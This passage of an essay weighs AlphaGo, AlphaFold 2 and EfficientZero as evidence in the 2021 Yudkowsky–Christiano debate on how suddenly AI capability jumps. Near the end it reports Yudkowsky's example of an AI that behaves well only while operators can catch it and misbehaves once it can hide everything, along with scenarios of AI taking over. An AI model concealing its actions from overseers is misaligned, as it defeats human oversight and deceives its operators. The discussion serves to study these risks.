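They tried many ways of combining these ideas. A version with one track for sequences and another for distances was already much better than the system that had come second at CASP. They then added a third track for positions in space, so that all three kinds of information could influence one another throughout the network. This was their own idea, and it improved the results further.

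RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the 2020 proteins. The researchers could also have tuned it to those proteins, since the structures were public by then. A better test came from CAMEO, a project that continuously tests prediction servers on structures about to become public. Over five weeks in May and June 2021, RoseTTAFold beat all the other servers on 69 medium and hard proteins. It needed about ten minutes on a single graphics card to predict the backbone of a protein with fewer than 400 amino acids.

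A capable university group therefore needed only an outline and about seven months to close much of the gap, which suggests that the necessary tools were already widely available in 2020. But Baker's group knew which five ideas to try and that the goal was achievable, so its result doesn't show that somebody else would soon have built AlphaFold 2 if DeepMind had not. AlQuraishi considered knowing that the problem could be solved a large part of the breakthrough, because before AlphaFold 2 nobody could say whether a solution would take a year or a century.

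### Was it useful?

In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to begin replacing laboratory methods. Christiano guessed that AlphaFold 2's value was small, but admitted that he knew little about the field. If Yudkowsky was right, a steady rise in accuracy could still have produced a sudden change in usefulness.

To find a protein's structure with X-rays, researchers record how a crystal scatters them, but the recording lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule. A good enough guess at the structure can supply the missing information. Baek and colleagues took four sets of X-ray data that other researchers had been unable to solve using known structures. They solved all four with RoseTTAFold's predictions, but none with predictions from trRosetta, Baker's earlier system.

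AlQuraishi describes trRosetta as very similar to the first AlphaFold, so this result supports Yudkowsky's distinction. Four difficult cases can't show how common such a threshold is, but they show that a rise in accuracy can turn a useless prediction into a useful one. AlphaFold 2 had a similar effect for Andrei Lupas, a biologist who assessed predictions at CASP. He told DeepMind that it had let his group solve a structure they had been stuck on for almost a decade.

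In these cases, the predictions made laboratory work easier but did not replace it. AlQuraishi thought X-ray work would benefit for the first few years, but that good predictions would then reduce demand for it because many biologists don't need an extremely precise structure. In an informal Twitter poll he ran in 2020, about 80% of respondents were pretty excited or very excited by AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and around 10% were unimpressed.

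Millions of researchers have since used AlphaFold's predictions, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received the Nobel Prize. This is strong evidence that Christiano underestimated AlphaFold's value to science, but much weaker evidence about its economic value. We can't tell from the number of users how many experiments they were able to skip or what those experiments would have cost. AlQuraishi also warned that AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, since most of the expense comes after researchers have found a promising molecule. Christiano may have been closer to the truth if he meant its economic effect in its first few years.

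### Progress after 2020

A second jump followed in 2022, in predicting how several proteins fit together into a complex. DeepMind had retrained AlphaFold 2 on complexes and released it as AlphaFold-Multimer, which most of the competing groups built into their own systems. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the share of complexes with at least one successful prediction rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022. AlQuraishi had predicted in 2020 that complexes would be easier than single proteins had been, because he thought the main scientific problem was solved.

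Progress has been slower since then. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) found a small improvement on single proteins in 2022 and almost none in 2024. It attributes the slowdown to the limits of the measurements, because most predictions already match the laboratory structures about as closely as experimental error allows. The number of poor predictions has continued to fall, so flat scores near the top of the GDT scale don't mean that the methods have stopped improving.

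That explanation doesn't work as well for complexes. Accuracy there rose only a little between 2022 and 2024, even though there was probably still room to improve, and part of the gain may have come from easier examples. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 on proteins. Predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets were often poor, probably because the two molecules have not evolved together, so their sequences contain few clues about where they touch.

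The structure of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, has been even harder to predict. In 2024, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did badly when there was no similar known structure to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. AlphaFold 2's success thus depended on decades of earlier laboratory work, and the method has not produced the same jump where such data are scarce.

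CASP (2026) described a "performance plateau" and focused its 2026 round on problems that deep learning had not solved. Its organisers told laboratories that a structure was probably too easy to include if AlphaFold 3 could predict it well. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes involving antibodies. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their answers. The rankings don't measure how much accuracy improved, and a direct comparison with 2024 would be misleading anyway because the 2026 proteins were chosen to be harder.

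DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team by then. iFeng's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report from July, says that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other teams over the previous year. DeepMind confirmed that some had gone to work on Gemini projects, enzymes, nuclear fusion and genomics, while others had joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nearly a quarter of the authors who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left it, including Jumper, who went to Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, said that it no longer organised its research around single scientific problems and was instead building general systems to help scientists.

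Randolph explained in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (*Scientific American*, August 2026) that AlphaFold had largely accomplished the task DeepMind built it for, and that researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. The reorganisation is therefore not a sign that AlphaFold had failed.

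## How much of each jump do money, people and computing explain?

DeepMind put far more people and computing into Go than anybody had before, and this probably explains most of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs. The same explanation works less well for AlphaFold 2, because perhaps a few hundred specialists were already working on protein structure and DeepMind trained the system with a fairly ordinary amount of computing. Neither judgement is very firm, because there is no good record of the effort put into Go programs before 2015 and DeepMind has not published what its projects cost.

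### Christiano's explanation

In the September 2021 debate, Christiano used "pull an AlphaGo" to describe what happens when a field's best results start coming from a large laboratory instead of an individual programmer. The Go program Zen, for example, was mostly the work of one person. Christiano thought even a change like this produced a jump of only a few years.

Suppose a program improves by 100 points for every million dollars spent on it. People spend a million a year for ten years, and then a company spends ten million in a single year. The program gains as much in that last year as in the previous ten, which looks like a jump on a graph of strength against time, but a graph of strength against total spending is a straight line. Christiano claims that Go looks more like the second graph once effort is taken into account. A company can increase spending this sharply only where earlier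 spending was small.

Yudkowsky wondered what a graph for Go would look like around AlphaGo's time if resources were held fixed. Christiano thought it would be "completely fine", but admitted that he didn't know much detail about what had happened and that this was more a prediction than an account of the facts. He said the answer for AlphaGo Zero would depend on exactly how strength varies with spending, though he expected most reasonable assumptions to come out roughly right.

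### What the old record can predict

Suppose Go programs gained 200 Elo points a year, the pace Christiano used, while the effort behind them doubled every two years. Each doubling of effort then bought 400 points. A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so it predicts

3.32 × 400 ≈ 1,330 more points.

AlphaGo Fan was about 1,200 points ahead of Crazy Stone. On these assumptions, a team that put in ten times the effort would be expected to produce a program about as strong as AlphaGo Fan, so the extra effort would explain the whole jump.

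But the answer changes enormously with the assumed growth in effort.

| Effort before 2015 | Elo points per doubling | Gain from tenfold effort | Effort needed for AlphaGo Zero's lead of 3,256 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled every year | 200 | 660 | 80,000 times as much |
| Doubled every two years | 400 | 1,330 | 280 times as much |
| Doubled every four years | 800 | 2,660 | 17 times as much |
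| Flat | Unknown | No prediction | No prediction |

If effort was flat, the 200 points a year must have come from something else, such as faster hardware or the gradual build-up of ideas, and we can't use the record to estimate what extra spending would do. DeepMind's programs gained about 1,360 points a year between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Master, roughly seven times the old pace. A sevenfold increase in effort would be enough to explain this if progress is proportional to effort, but we would have to assume that, because we can't infer it from the history of Go programs.

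The number of Go programmers came much closer to staying flat or growing slowly than to doubling every two years. Grace's trend covers three decades, and 15 doublings would have multiplied that number by about 33,000. But Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that the computing power Go programs used has doubled about once a year since 1990. That corresponds to the top row of the table, which is the least favorable to Christiano. His expectation that most reasonable assumptions would work therefore looks optimistic, at least for AlphaGo Zero.

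### Who was working on each problem?

AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that Go had a handful of researchers and no direct applications beyond the game. He says protein structure prediction had dozens of academic groups, with researchers "likely numbering in the (low) hundreds", and decades of accumulated expertise. DeepMind beat the academic groups in 2018 with a team of about ten.

The author lists of DeepMind's papers give a rough idea of the size of its later teams. They don't measure working time, since some authors contribute for only a few weeks and some engineers aren't listed.

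| System | People already in the field | DeepMind's team | Training computing (arithmetic operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | A handful | 20 authors | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo Zero | A handful, plus teams that followed AlphaGo | 17 authors | About 2 × 10^23 |
| AlphaFold (2018) | Perhaps the low hundreds | About 10 researchers | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Perhaps the low hundreds | 34 authors | 3.0 × 10^21 |

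DeepMind's Go team may have been larger than all its serious competitors combined. Its protein-prediction team was a small fraction of the field, so headcount can't explain DeepMind's lead there unless one large team achieves more than the same people would in separate groups.

### How unusual was the training?

AlphaGo was an outlier in computing across all of AI, not just Go. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, date a new class of very large training runs to AlphaGo in late 2015. These runs began at 100 to 1,000 times the computing of the earlier trend. They presume that large companies could break the trend because they had larger budgets. They are not confident that the large runs form a separate class, because they first picked the runs out by eye.

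According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used to build AI systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first systems whose training took more than 10^23 operations, over ten times as many as any earlier system. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took only about 1.5 times as many as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at around 2 × 10^23. That is about 27,000 times what Google used to train the first Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which it had published four months before AlphaGo Zero.

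However, a more recent table from Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10^20, which would make it unremarkable for 2017. This figure is probably lower because it leaves out self-play. The 40-day version played 29 million games. At around 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, this required about 9 trillion evaluations of the network. DeepMind adjusted the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6 billion positions. Learning from a position takes roughly as much arithmetic as evaluating three, so the adjustments took only as much computing as 19 billion evaluations. Self-play therefore needed nearly 500 times as much computing as the adjustments. Multiplying the table's figure by 500 gives about 3 × 10^23, close to the older estimate.

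How far AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero stand out depends on whether one counts the computing used to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves both out of its main trend for the largest AI systems, partly because most of their computing went into these simulations. Including them lowers the estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2 times a year to 3.3. But an estimate of how much DeepMind spent has to include the simulated games, since AlphaGo Zero had no other games to learn from.

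Google's rental prices give a rough estimate of the training cost. In early 2018, Google charged $6.50 an hour for a unit of its AI chips rated at 180 trillion operations a second. If training ran at a third of that speed, 2 × 10^23 operations would have taken about 930,000 hours of rental and cost about $6 million. DeepMind's true cost could easily have been several times higher or lower, and the estimate excludes salaries and every experiment before the final run. Even so, no one writing a Go program at home could have spent a similar amount.

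By the same method, AlphaFold 2's final training run would have cost about $90,000. It used around a seventieth as much computing as AlphaGo Zero and a hundredth as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI lists ProtBERT-BFD, a May 2021 protein language model from the Technical University of Munich and several partners, as using 13 times as much computing as AlphaFold 2. ProtBERT-BFD was not designed to output protein structures, so the comparison doesn't show which method was better, but it does show that groups other than DeepMind could train models on this scale.

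### How much strength does computing buy?

The best evidence comes from smaller games, for which researchers can train hundreds of systems. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones then rated the networks against one another and against a program that plays perfectly.

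Between random play and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computing, or about 150 points per doubling. The rate was the same on every board. Jones had wondered whether there would be sudden spikes, which might have meant that a network had discovered some key insight, but found none.

A program trained with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones credits Christiano with pointing out a simple process that behaves the same way. Each player draws one random number for each unit of computing, and whoever has the highest number wins. A player with twice as many numbers as its opponent holds two thirds of them, and so has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. If the resemblance is more than a coincidence, extra computing may work by giving a program more attempts at finding a good strategy.

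Neumann and Gros (2022) later found a smaller effect in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained networks to play Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate part of the board after each move. Ratings again rose smoothly until play was nearly perfect, but by only about 220 points per tenfold increase in computing. This is less than half of Jones's figure, and Neumann and Gros don't know why. The two studies used different games, and Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

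| Study | Game | What increased | Elo points per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones | Hex | Training computing | 150 |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four and Pentago | Training computing | 66 |
| Grace | Go | Computing during play | About 100 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Go | Computing power of the programs' hardware | 74 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Chess | Computing power of the programs' hardware | 73 |

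The last two rows are correlations across many years, so they may include gains from better methods that arrived along with better hardware. Differences in computing accounted for 49% of the variation in strength in Go, compared with 88% in chess. Go programs on similar hardware therefore differed a lot in strength, and better ideas could explain more of the variation in Go than in chess.

Thompson and colleagues' rate allows a rough estimate of how much hardware contributed to AlphaGo's lead. If the distributed version of AlphaGo Fan had about a thousand times Crazy Stone's computing power, which is only a guess, the rate implies a lead of about 740 points. The actual lead was about 1,200, so hardware could account for more than half of it. But the older programs could not have used AlphaGo's graphics chips. The computing and the new method were only valuable together, so it's a mistake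 to assume that the progress explained by computing would have happened anyway.

From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, training computing grew about 500-fold and the rating rose by 2,041 points. At Neumann and Gros's rate, that much extra computing would add 600 points, and at Jones's rate about 1,360. If Go behaves like the smaller games these rates come from, the extra computing explains between 30% and two thirds of the gain. Better algorithms presumably explain the rest.

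Jones also found that more training can reduce the computing needed during play. On the 9 by 9 board, a network with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. This may be why AlphaGo Zero needed so few chips to play. Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware, but he counted only the hardware used during play, and DeepMind had moved much of the computing to training. A full correction for computing would therefore be larger, which supports his argument.

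### Why were the copies so cheap?

KataGo cost little to train by comparison. Wu reported that it passed Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, which would cost around $40,000 at about $3 per chip per hour. He was the paper's only author, although his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, supplied the hardware. So within two years of AlphaGo Zero, one programmer could again produce a leading Go program.

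AlphaFold 2 also has a successor, OpenFold, an open-source version that AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University and its collaborators built from DeepMind's published description. They trained it from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Since the design is nearly the same, one complete training run should also cost roughly $90,000, or perhaps a few times more on less suitable hardware.

Neither case shows that the original discovery was cheap, because people who make a copy can skip the failed attempts. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 designs at $20,000 each, then spends $100,000 to train the successful one in full. The discovery costs $4.1 million in computing, but a copy costs $100,000. Published estimates usually cover just the final training run. Sevilla and colleagues, for example, leave out earlier runs because developers often don't report how many they tried.

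AlQuraishi reports that while developing the first AlphaFold, DeepMind tried complicated ways of assembling a protein from fragments, and discovered only halfway through the 2018 contest that a much simpler method worked as well. He thought the team probably wouldn't have found its simple ideas without the staff and computers to test so many others quickly. He credited about half of the improvement to those ideas and half to sophisticated engineering of the network.

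Later copies also cost less because computing gets cheaper. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in such runs has grown four- to five-fold a year. Together, these figures suggest that a dollar has bought nearly twice as much computing each year. This accounts for a small part of the difference in cost between AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, and Wu's improvements to the training method account for much of the rest.

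The copies show that an expensive final run was not always necessary. If a university could afford to train AlphaFold 2 once somebody had described it, then a lack of computing for that run had not held universities back. They lacked the design, along with the people and the freedom to test hundreds of alternatives. Money can buy those too, but it is harder to estimate how much would have been enough.

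### Go, chess and proteins

The explanation fits Go best. The field was tiny, DeepMind's team was large, and the increase in computing was enormous. Facebook's DarkForest used a method similar to AlphaGo's, and Facebook could afford as large a project as Google could. But DarkForest had only two named developers, and it produced no jump, as Christiano would expect. DeepMind may also have had better ideas, especially the value network, and comparing one pair of programs can't show whether ideas or resources made the difference.

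More effort probably explains a smaller share of AlphaGo Zero's jump. Its paper had about as many authors as AlphaGo's, so the main increase was in computing, which seems to account for at most two thirds of the gain over AlphaGo.

In chess, AlphaZero's small rating lead may partly reflect how little computing DeepMind used. AlphaZero played 44 million training games with 800 simulations a move, on a smaller board than Go's and with a network half as deep as the largest AlphaGo Zero's. That is roughly 10^22 operations, perhaps a twentieth of AlphaGo Zero's total. A small lead from less computing would fit Christiano's general idea that jumps in progress follow jumps in spending, but it would not show that a crowded field prevents jumps in progress.

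Proteins are the hardest case for Christiano, who said in 2021 that he had no idea how large the community working on the problem was. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers to measure how much computing had helped, but found usable figures for only five systems. Among these, a tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 6.7 points in GDT. AlphaFold 2 used about 30 times as much computing as the first AlphaFold. At that rate, the gain should have been about 10 points, but the best score on the hardest proteins rose by 27. Even 10 points is probably an overestimate, because AlphaFold 2 is one of the five systems and raises the estimated rate.

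Effort could still be an explanation if its concentration mattered more than its amount. AlQuraishi complained that the groups guarded their discoveries until each CASP round was over, so the field learned from its results only once every two years. DeepMind's researchers could share theirs with one another at any time. Academic laboratories had almost no well-paid software engineers, and drug companies, which had the most obvious reason to care about protein structures, had spent "virtually no resources" on better methods for predicting them. He called the problem badly neglected. On this view, a coordinated team could make many gains that hundreds of researchers in separate groups had missed.

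This has some merit, but it makes the explanation less useful for predicting jumps. Before 2018, anyone counting specialists would have called protein prediction a competitive field. If we call it neglected only because a better-organised team later beat everyone, no jump could count against the explanation. To avoid this, Christiano would need a measure of effort that people could apply in advance, such as the number of full-time engineers or the budget of the largest single team.

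Yudkowsky had a different explanation for AlphaFold 2. He thought that its ingredients were scattered across AI research, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them into such a complicated system without an example to follow. This is partly a claim about resources, since DeepMind could afford to hire the people who knew how. But a competitor could not have acquired the same skill just by matching DeepMind's budget, and counts of staff or computing don't measure it.

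### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky could accept that effort fully explains the jump in Go and still think the case supports him. He thinks important technologies often begin in fields where few people have worked, and a large laboratory could produce a similar jump by entering one of them. A slightly worse version of a technology may attract little money because it isn't yet exciting enough to persuade a board to invest $100 million. The investment then arrives all at once, after somebody has shown that the method works.

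He also doubted that a rich industry would spread its money evenly across methods. Companies might be spending trillions of dollars on AI in general while the crucial method sits on what he called a "weird outskirt". Somebody could then put a billion dollars into that method before anybody else had put in a hundred million. Spending on it would jump as sharply as DeepMind's did in Go, even though total spending on AI grew smoothly.

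Christiano answered that big jumps in neglected fields usually reach levels of performance that don't matter much, because if they did matter, more people would already be working there. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. Go fits this pattern well, since a stronger Go program was worth little to anyone outside the game, but AlphaFold 2 fits it poorly. Drug companies had good reasons to want accurate protein structures but hardly invested in predicting them, so people don't always try hard to get a result just because it would be valuable.

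## How did the two sides use these cases in 2021?

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 to argue that a small step in technique can produce a large jump in ability, so people may get little warning before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano agreed that both systems were to some degree evidence of jumps, but he answered that jumps happen mostly where few people are working, and that a great many people will be working on AI by the time it can transform the world. The two cases could not settle the debate, because Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagreed about whether the decisive work on AI will happen in a crowded field.

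### The 2017 exchange with Robin Hanson

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson thought an AI would need a lot of knowledge about each field it worked in and specialised components from many companies. In his view, a single laboratory could not get far ahead because it would depend on all the others.

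Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson on both points, because it used no human knowledge of Go and DeepMind built it from a few simple parts without a market of suppliers. If nobody else could build one, he reasoned, either Google had chips that other people couldn't get or DeepMind was unusually good at using published ideas. The speed also impressed him. He had expected runaway progress to come from AI improving itself, but people made all the improvements that took Go programs from never threatening a professional to far beyond any human in two years.

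DeepMind's lead in Go was short, since a single programmer using his employer's hardware built a leading program of the same kind within two years. But a short lead could be enough for Yudkowsky's argument if the first system to get ahead were powerful enough to stop anyone from catching up.

Hanson replied that AI had often progressed quickly on narrow tasks. He cared more about how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool, like sorting algorithms and linear regression, which also outperform people at many specific tasks. Programmers solve most problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, so he learned little from the discovery of one more. He thought broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, would provide the best evidence of how complex such systems need to be.

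By 2021, Yudkowsky thought some of this evidence had arrived. GPT-3 could handle many kinds of text with one fairly simple design, and he counted its generality as a refutation of Hanson. But Hanson had argued that AI would need an economy's worth of separate components, while Christiano claimed only that somebody would build slightly worse versions first. Evidence against Hanson was therefore not necessarily evidence against Christiano, although Yudkowsky often treated their positions as closely related.

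### Yudkowsky's argument from precursors

Yudkowsky accepted, at least in some sense, Christiano's premise that somebody would build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one. But he did not think this meant the slightly worse AI would already transform the world.

His argument began with AlphaGo. Most of its technology already existed, including the basic mathematics of neural networks and the methods for training them. Somebody could have lined up its precursors, each a little more advanced than the last, but their playing strength would not have risen smoothly.

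Yudkowsky then argued more generally that an AI with 19 of the 20 insights it needs has 95% of the technology but may have much less than 95% of the intelligence. Effects on the world need not grow steadily with intelligence either. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. He concluded that steady progress in technology does not guarantee steady progress in results.

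A modest improvement can turn a nearly useless system into a useful one. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time, and one at 99% finishes it 82% of the time. However, a system at 95% would finish the job 36% of the time, and many people would pay for that. The jump appears only if nobody builds and sells the 95% system, which is why so much of the debate was about who would be working on what.

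Yudkowsky also thought that, depending on an AI's environment, a small difference in its ability could lead to a large difference in its behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. If it could hide everything, it could misbehave without being caught. Its operators would therefore not see bad behaviour increase gradually as its ability to hide improved from 95% to 100%.

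He offered these cases as counterexamples to an inference and complained that people tended to mistake any one scenario for the basis of his whole view. A counterexample only has to be possible, so AlphaGo works well as one even if it was just a few years ahead of its trend. But Christiano's claim was about what usually happens, and a single case can't show how often small steps produce large jumps.

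### Why would nobody build the version in the middle?

Yudkowsky answered that people overlook important approaches, sometimes for a long time. Christiano summarised this as a belief in "hidden secrets", which might be ways of making AI much more intelligent or applications that would earn enormous profits. If few people invest in finding such a secret, whoever finds it can leap ahead.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was machine translation, which he guessed perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on. He thought most of them were applying existing techniques to another language, or making some tiny change that beat the record by 1.2% and earned them a publication. GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough that much better translation should be possible, but he thought people could go on failing to notice this indefinitely. He saw protein structure prediction as a similar case, because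 nobody before DeepMind had seriously tried putting a lot of work and computing into it.

He also used an analogy with human evolution. Suppose investors had been watching animals evolve and cared only about speed. They would have invested in cheetahs and perhaps copied ideas from falcons. They would have ignored humans, because intelligence didn't help people go faster than a cheetah until they had enough of it to build machines, and by then humans already dominated the planet. Companies might similarly spend heavily on factory robots while ignoring the line of research that leads to general AI, because its early systems make poor robots.

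Christiano accepted most of the analogy but thought it left out the most important job. Companies want AI that can design better robots as well as operate them, and above all they want AI that can help with AI research. The evolution of cheetahs had no equivalent, because early humans weren't used to breed faster cheetahs. Christiano expected a mediocre version of general AI to be extremely valuable for research years before anyone had a version that could take over the world, so investors would notice it in time.

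Yudkowsky responded that replacing human robot designers sounded "like the world is about to end or has already ended". The analogy at least showed where they disagreed. Christiano expected a period of years in which AI did much of the research but was not yet overwhelming, while Yudkowsky expected that period to be very short or not to occur at all.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano relied on two generalisations, which he described as typically true and not as laws. The first is that when many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, giant jumps are rare and contribute little of the total progress. The second is that many people usually work on a problem if solving it would be worth a lot of money. AI that could transform the world would be worth more than almost anything else, so he expected the field to be very crowded by the time anyone was close to building it.

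Computer Go had not been a crowded field, so a jump there did not surprise him much. He conceded that AlphaGo Zero's lead was large, eventually estimating it at around ten years, and called it "pretty impressive". But he thought the first AlphaGo was a poor example of a clever idea producing a leap, because it was "just plugging in neural networks to existing go algorithms" in almost the most obvious way.

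Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought AlphaGo contained little that was new, but they drew opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky concluded that a small idea can have a huge effect, while Christiano concluded that there had been no secret, only a large team willing to do something fairly obvious that hobbyists had lacked the resources to do. Christiano probably went too far when he added that AlphaGo's "bells and whistles don't really matter", since AlphaGo lost about two stones of strength when DeepMind switched off its value network.

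A similar idea could still make a big difference to a single project in a crowded field. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI system may not work at all until its builders learn about batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time, but he thought it seldom produces a large jump in the best result so far, because the leading teams have already made the easy improvements.

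He expected the leading teams to be far better funded in future. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent around $100 billion a year on computer hardware research and $10 billion on AI research, and he imagined this spending growing to trillions. He thought a newcomer could not overtake an industry of that size as DeepMind had overtaken Go programmers. But his expectations would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

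Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He suggested asking how long any given AI system would take to reach overwhelming power without human help, and he guessed that this time was halving each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate an AI that needed two years would appear about 13 years before one that needed two hours.

The process would eventually speed up, because AI would do the research faster than people could. In the most extreme scenario Christiano found plausible, AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then in six months, then in three, and so on. Those shrinking intervals add up to one year, so even he could imagine a final phase about that short. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky allowed for anything from two hours to a couple of years. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less than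 their language suggested, and much of their disagreement was about how useful AI would already be before the final phase began.

Christiano also told Yudkowsky that if progress in AI's ability to improve AI were like AlphaZero, "it would happen extremely fast". This remark is the clearest link between the game-playing programs and the dispute about takeoff. Christiano denied that AI research would be as neglected as Go, but he did not deny that such a jump in AI research would be dangerous.

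### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky suggested that he was thinking about an innovation while Christiano was thinking about an industry. An innovation is a particular thing that works for the first time, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane. In an industry, many companies make a product a little better every year, and their combined progress often follows a smooth curve. Christiano agreed with this description and added that innovations seldom have large effects at first, because they "start small and then become more industry-like as they scale up". He thought deep learning was already well on the way to becoming an industry.

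Cotra explained how the same technology could jump on one measure and not on another. Before the Wright brothers, almost nobody was trying to make powered aeroplanes fly higher, so the height they reached could jump. Many people were already trying to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, and the first flight did not change that cost. She said that, in Christiano's view, weak prototypes such as AlphaGo and GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, had already been AI's equivalent of the first flight. If so, AlphaGo could be a real jump without showing how AI will progress once it matters economically.

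Atomic bombs were harder to fit into this account, and Christiano called them the outer limit of what seemed plausible to him. But the bomb project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, by his estimate, so this was not a small team in a neglected field. Yudkowsky replied that somebody could probably draw a graph that made even the bomb look like business as usual, for instance by dividing the destruction it caused by the whole arms industry's spending. He meant this as a criticism of looking at industries, because such a graph would not have usefully warned the people of Hiroshima.

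Christiano called AlphaFold 2 "a datapoint against my view", although not a strong one. He predicted that DeepMind's team would turn out to be "pretty big relative to the other people" competing at CASP. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had used about 20 deep learning researchers, and that the previous best effort had used one to three less impressive ones.

The AlphaFold 2 paper had 34 authors, in a field of perhaps a few hundred specialists, so Christiano's prediction was right if he meant any single competing group but wrong if he meant all of them together. He had also said that he wouldn't be surprised to see a newcomer dominate if its team was as large as all earlier efforts combined, especially if those efforts had been badly coordinated. Work on protein prediction was badly coordinated, but DeepMind's team was much smaller than that.

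### EfficientZero

In November 2021, the debaters could test their views on a new result. Academic researchers had released EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It was based on DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns how a game works without being given the rules.

MuZero looks ahead using an internal model of the game. DeepMind trained this model only to predict rewards, the eventual score and the best moves, so it learned little from each frame. EfficientZero's developers also trained their model to predict the internal state that the network would compute from the real next screen after each move. A state consists of at least several hundred numbers, so the program could learn much more from every frame. A smaller academic group had already used this idea in a program called SPR, but without MuZero's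 tree search.

Yudkowsky posted the result and commented that, if true, it looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to modern AI. He thought it especially relevant because DeepMind had put a lot of effort into MuZero, which he considered close to the main path towards general AI. MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many as EfficientZero.

However, MuZero had also reached higher scores with all those frames. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that the useful comparison was how many frames the older method would need to match the new one. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated from a graph in the paper that a version of MuZero designed to use fewer frames would need about four times as many. Christiano then gave rough guesses for the two previous years, a fourfold gain followed by a twofold one, which make an eightfold gain in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year.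 If gains multiply from one year to the next, AI Impacts' formula can convert these figures into years of progress.

| EfficientZero's gain in efficiency | Years of progress at the earlier pace | Years elapsed | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times, Branwen's estimate | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 times, from the raw number of frames | 7.3 | 1 | 6.3 |

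The earlier pace is only Christiano's guess, and he suspected that EfficientZero's true gain was more than fourfold. When Yudkowsky asked the paper's first author, he was told that the team hadn't measured the gain systematically because the experiments would cost too much. But even a tenfold gain would have put EfficientZero little more than a year ahead, so it looks like AlphaGo Zero only under the misleading comparison.

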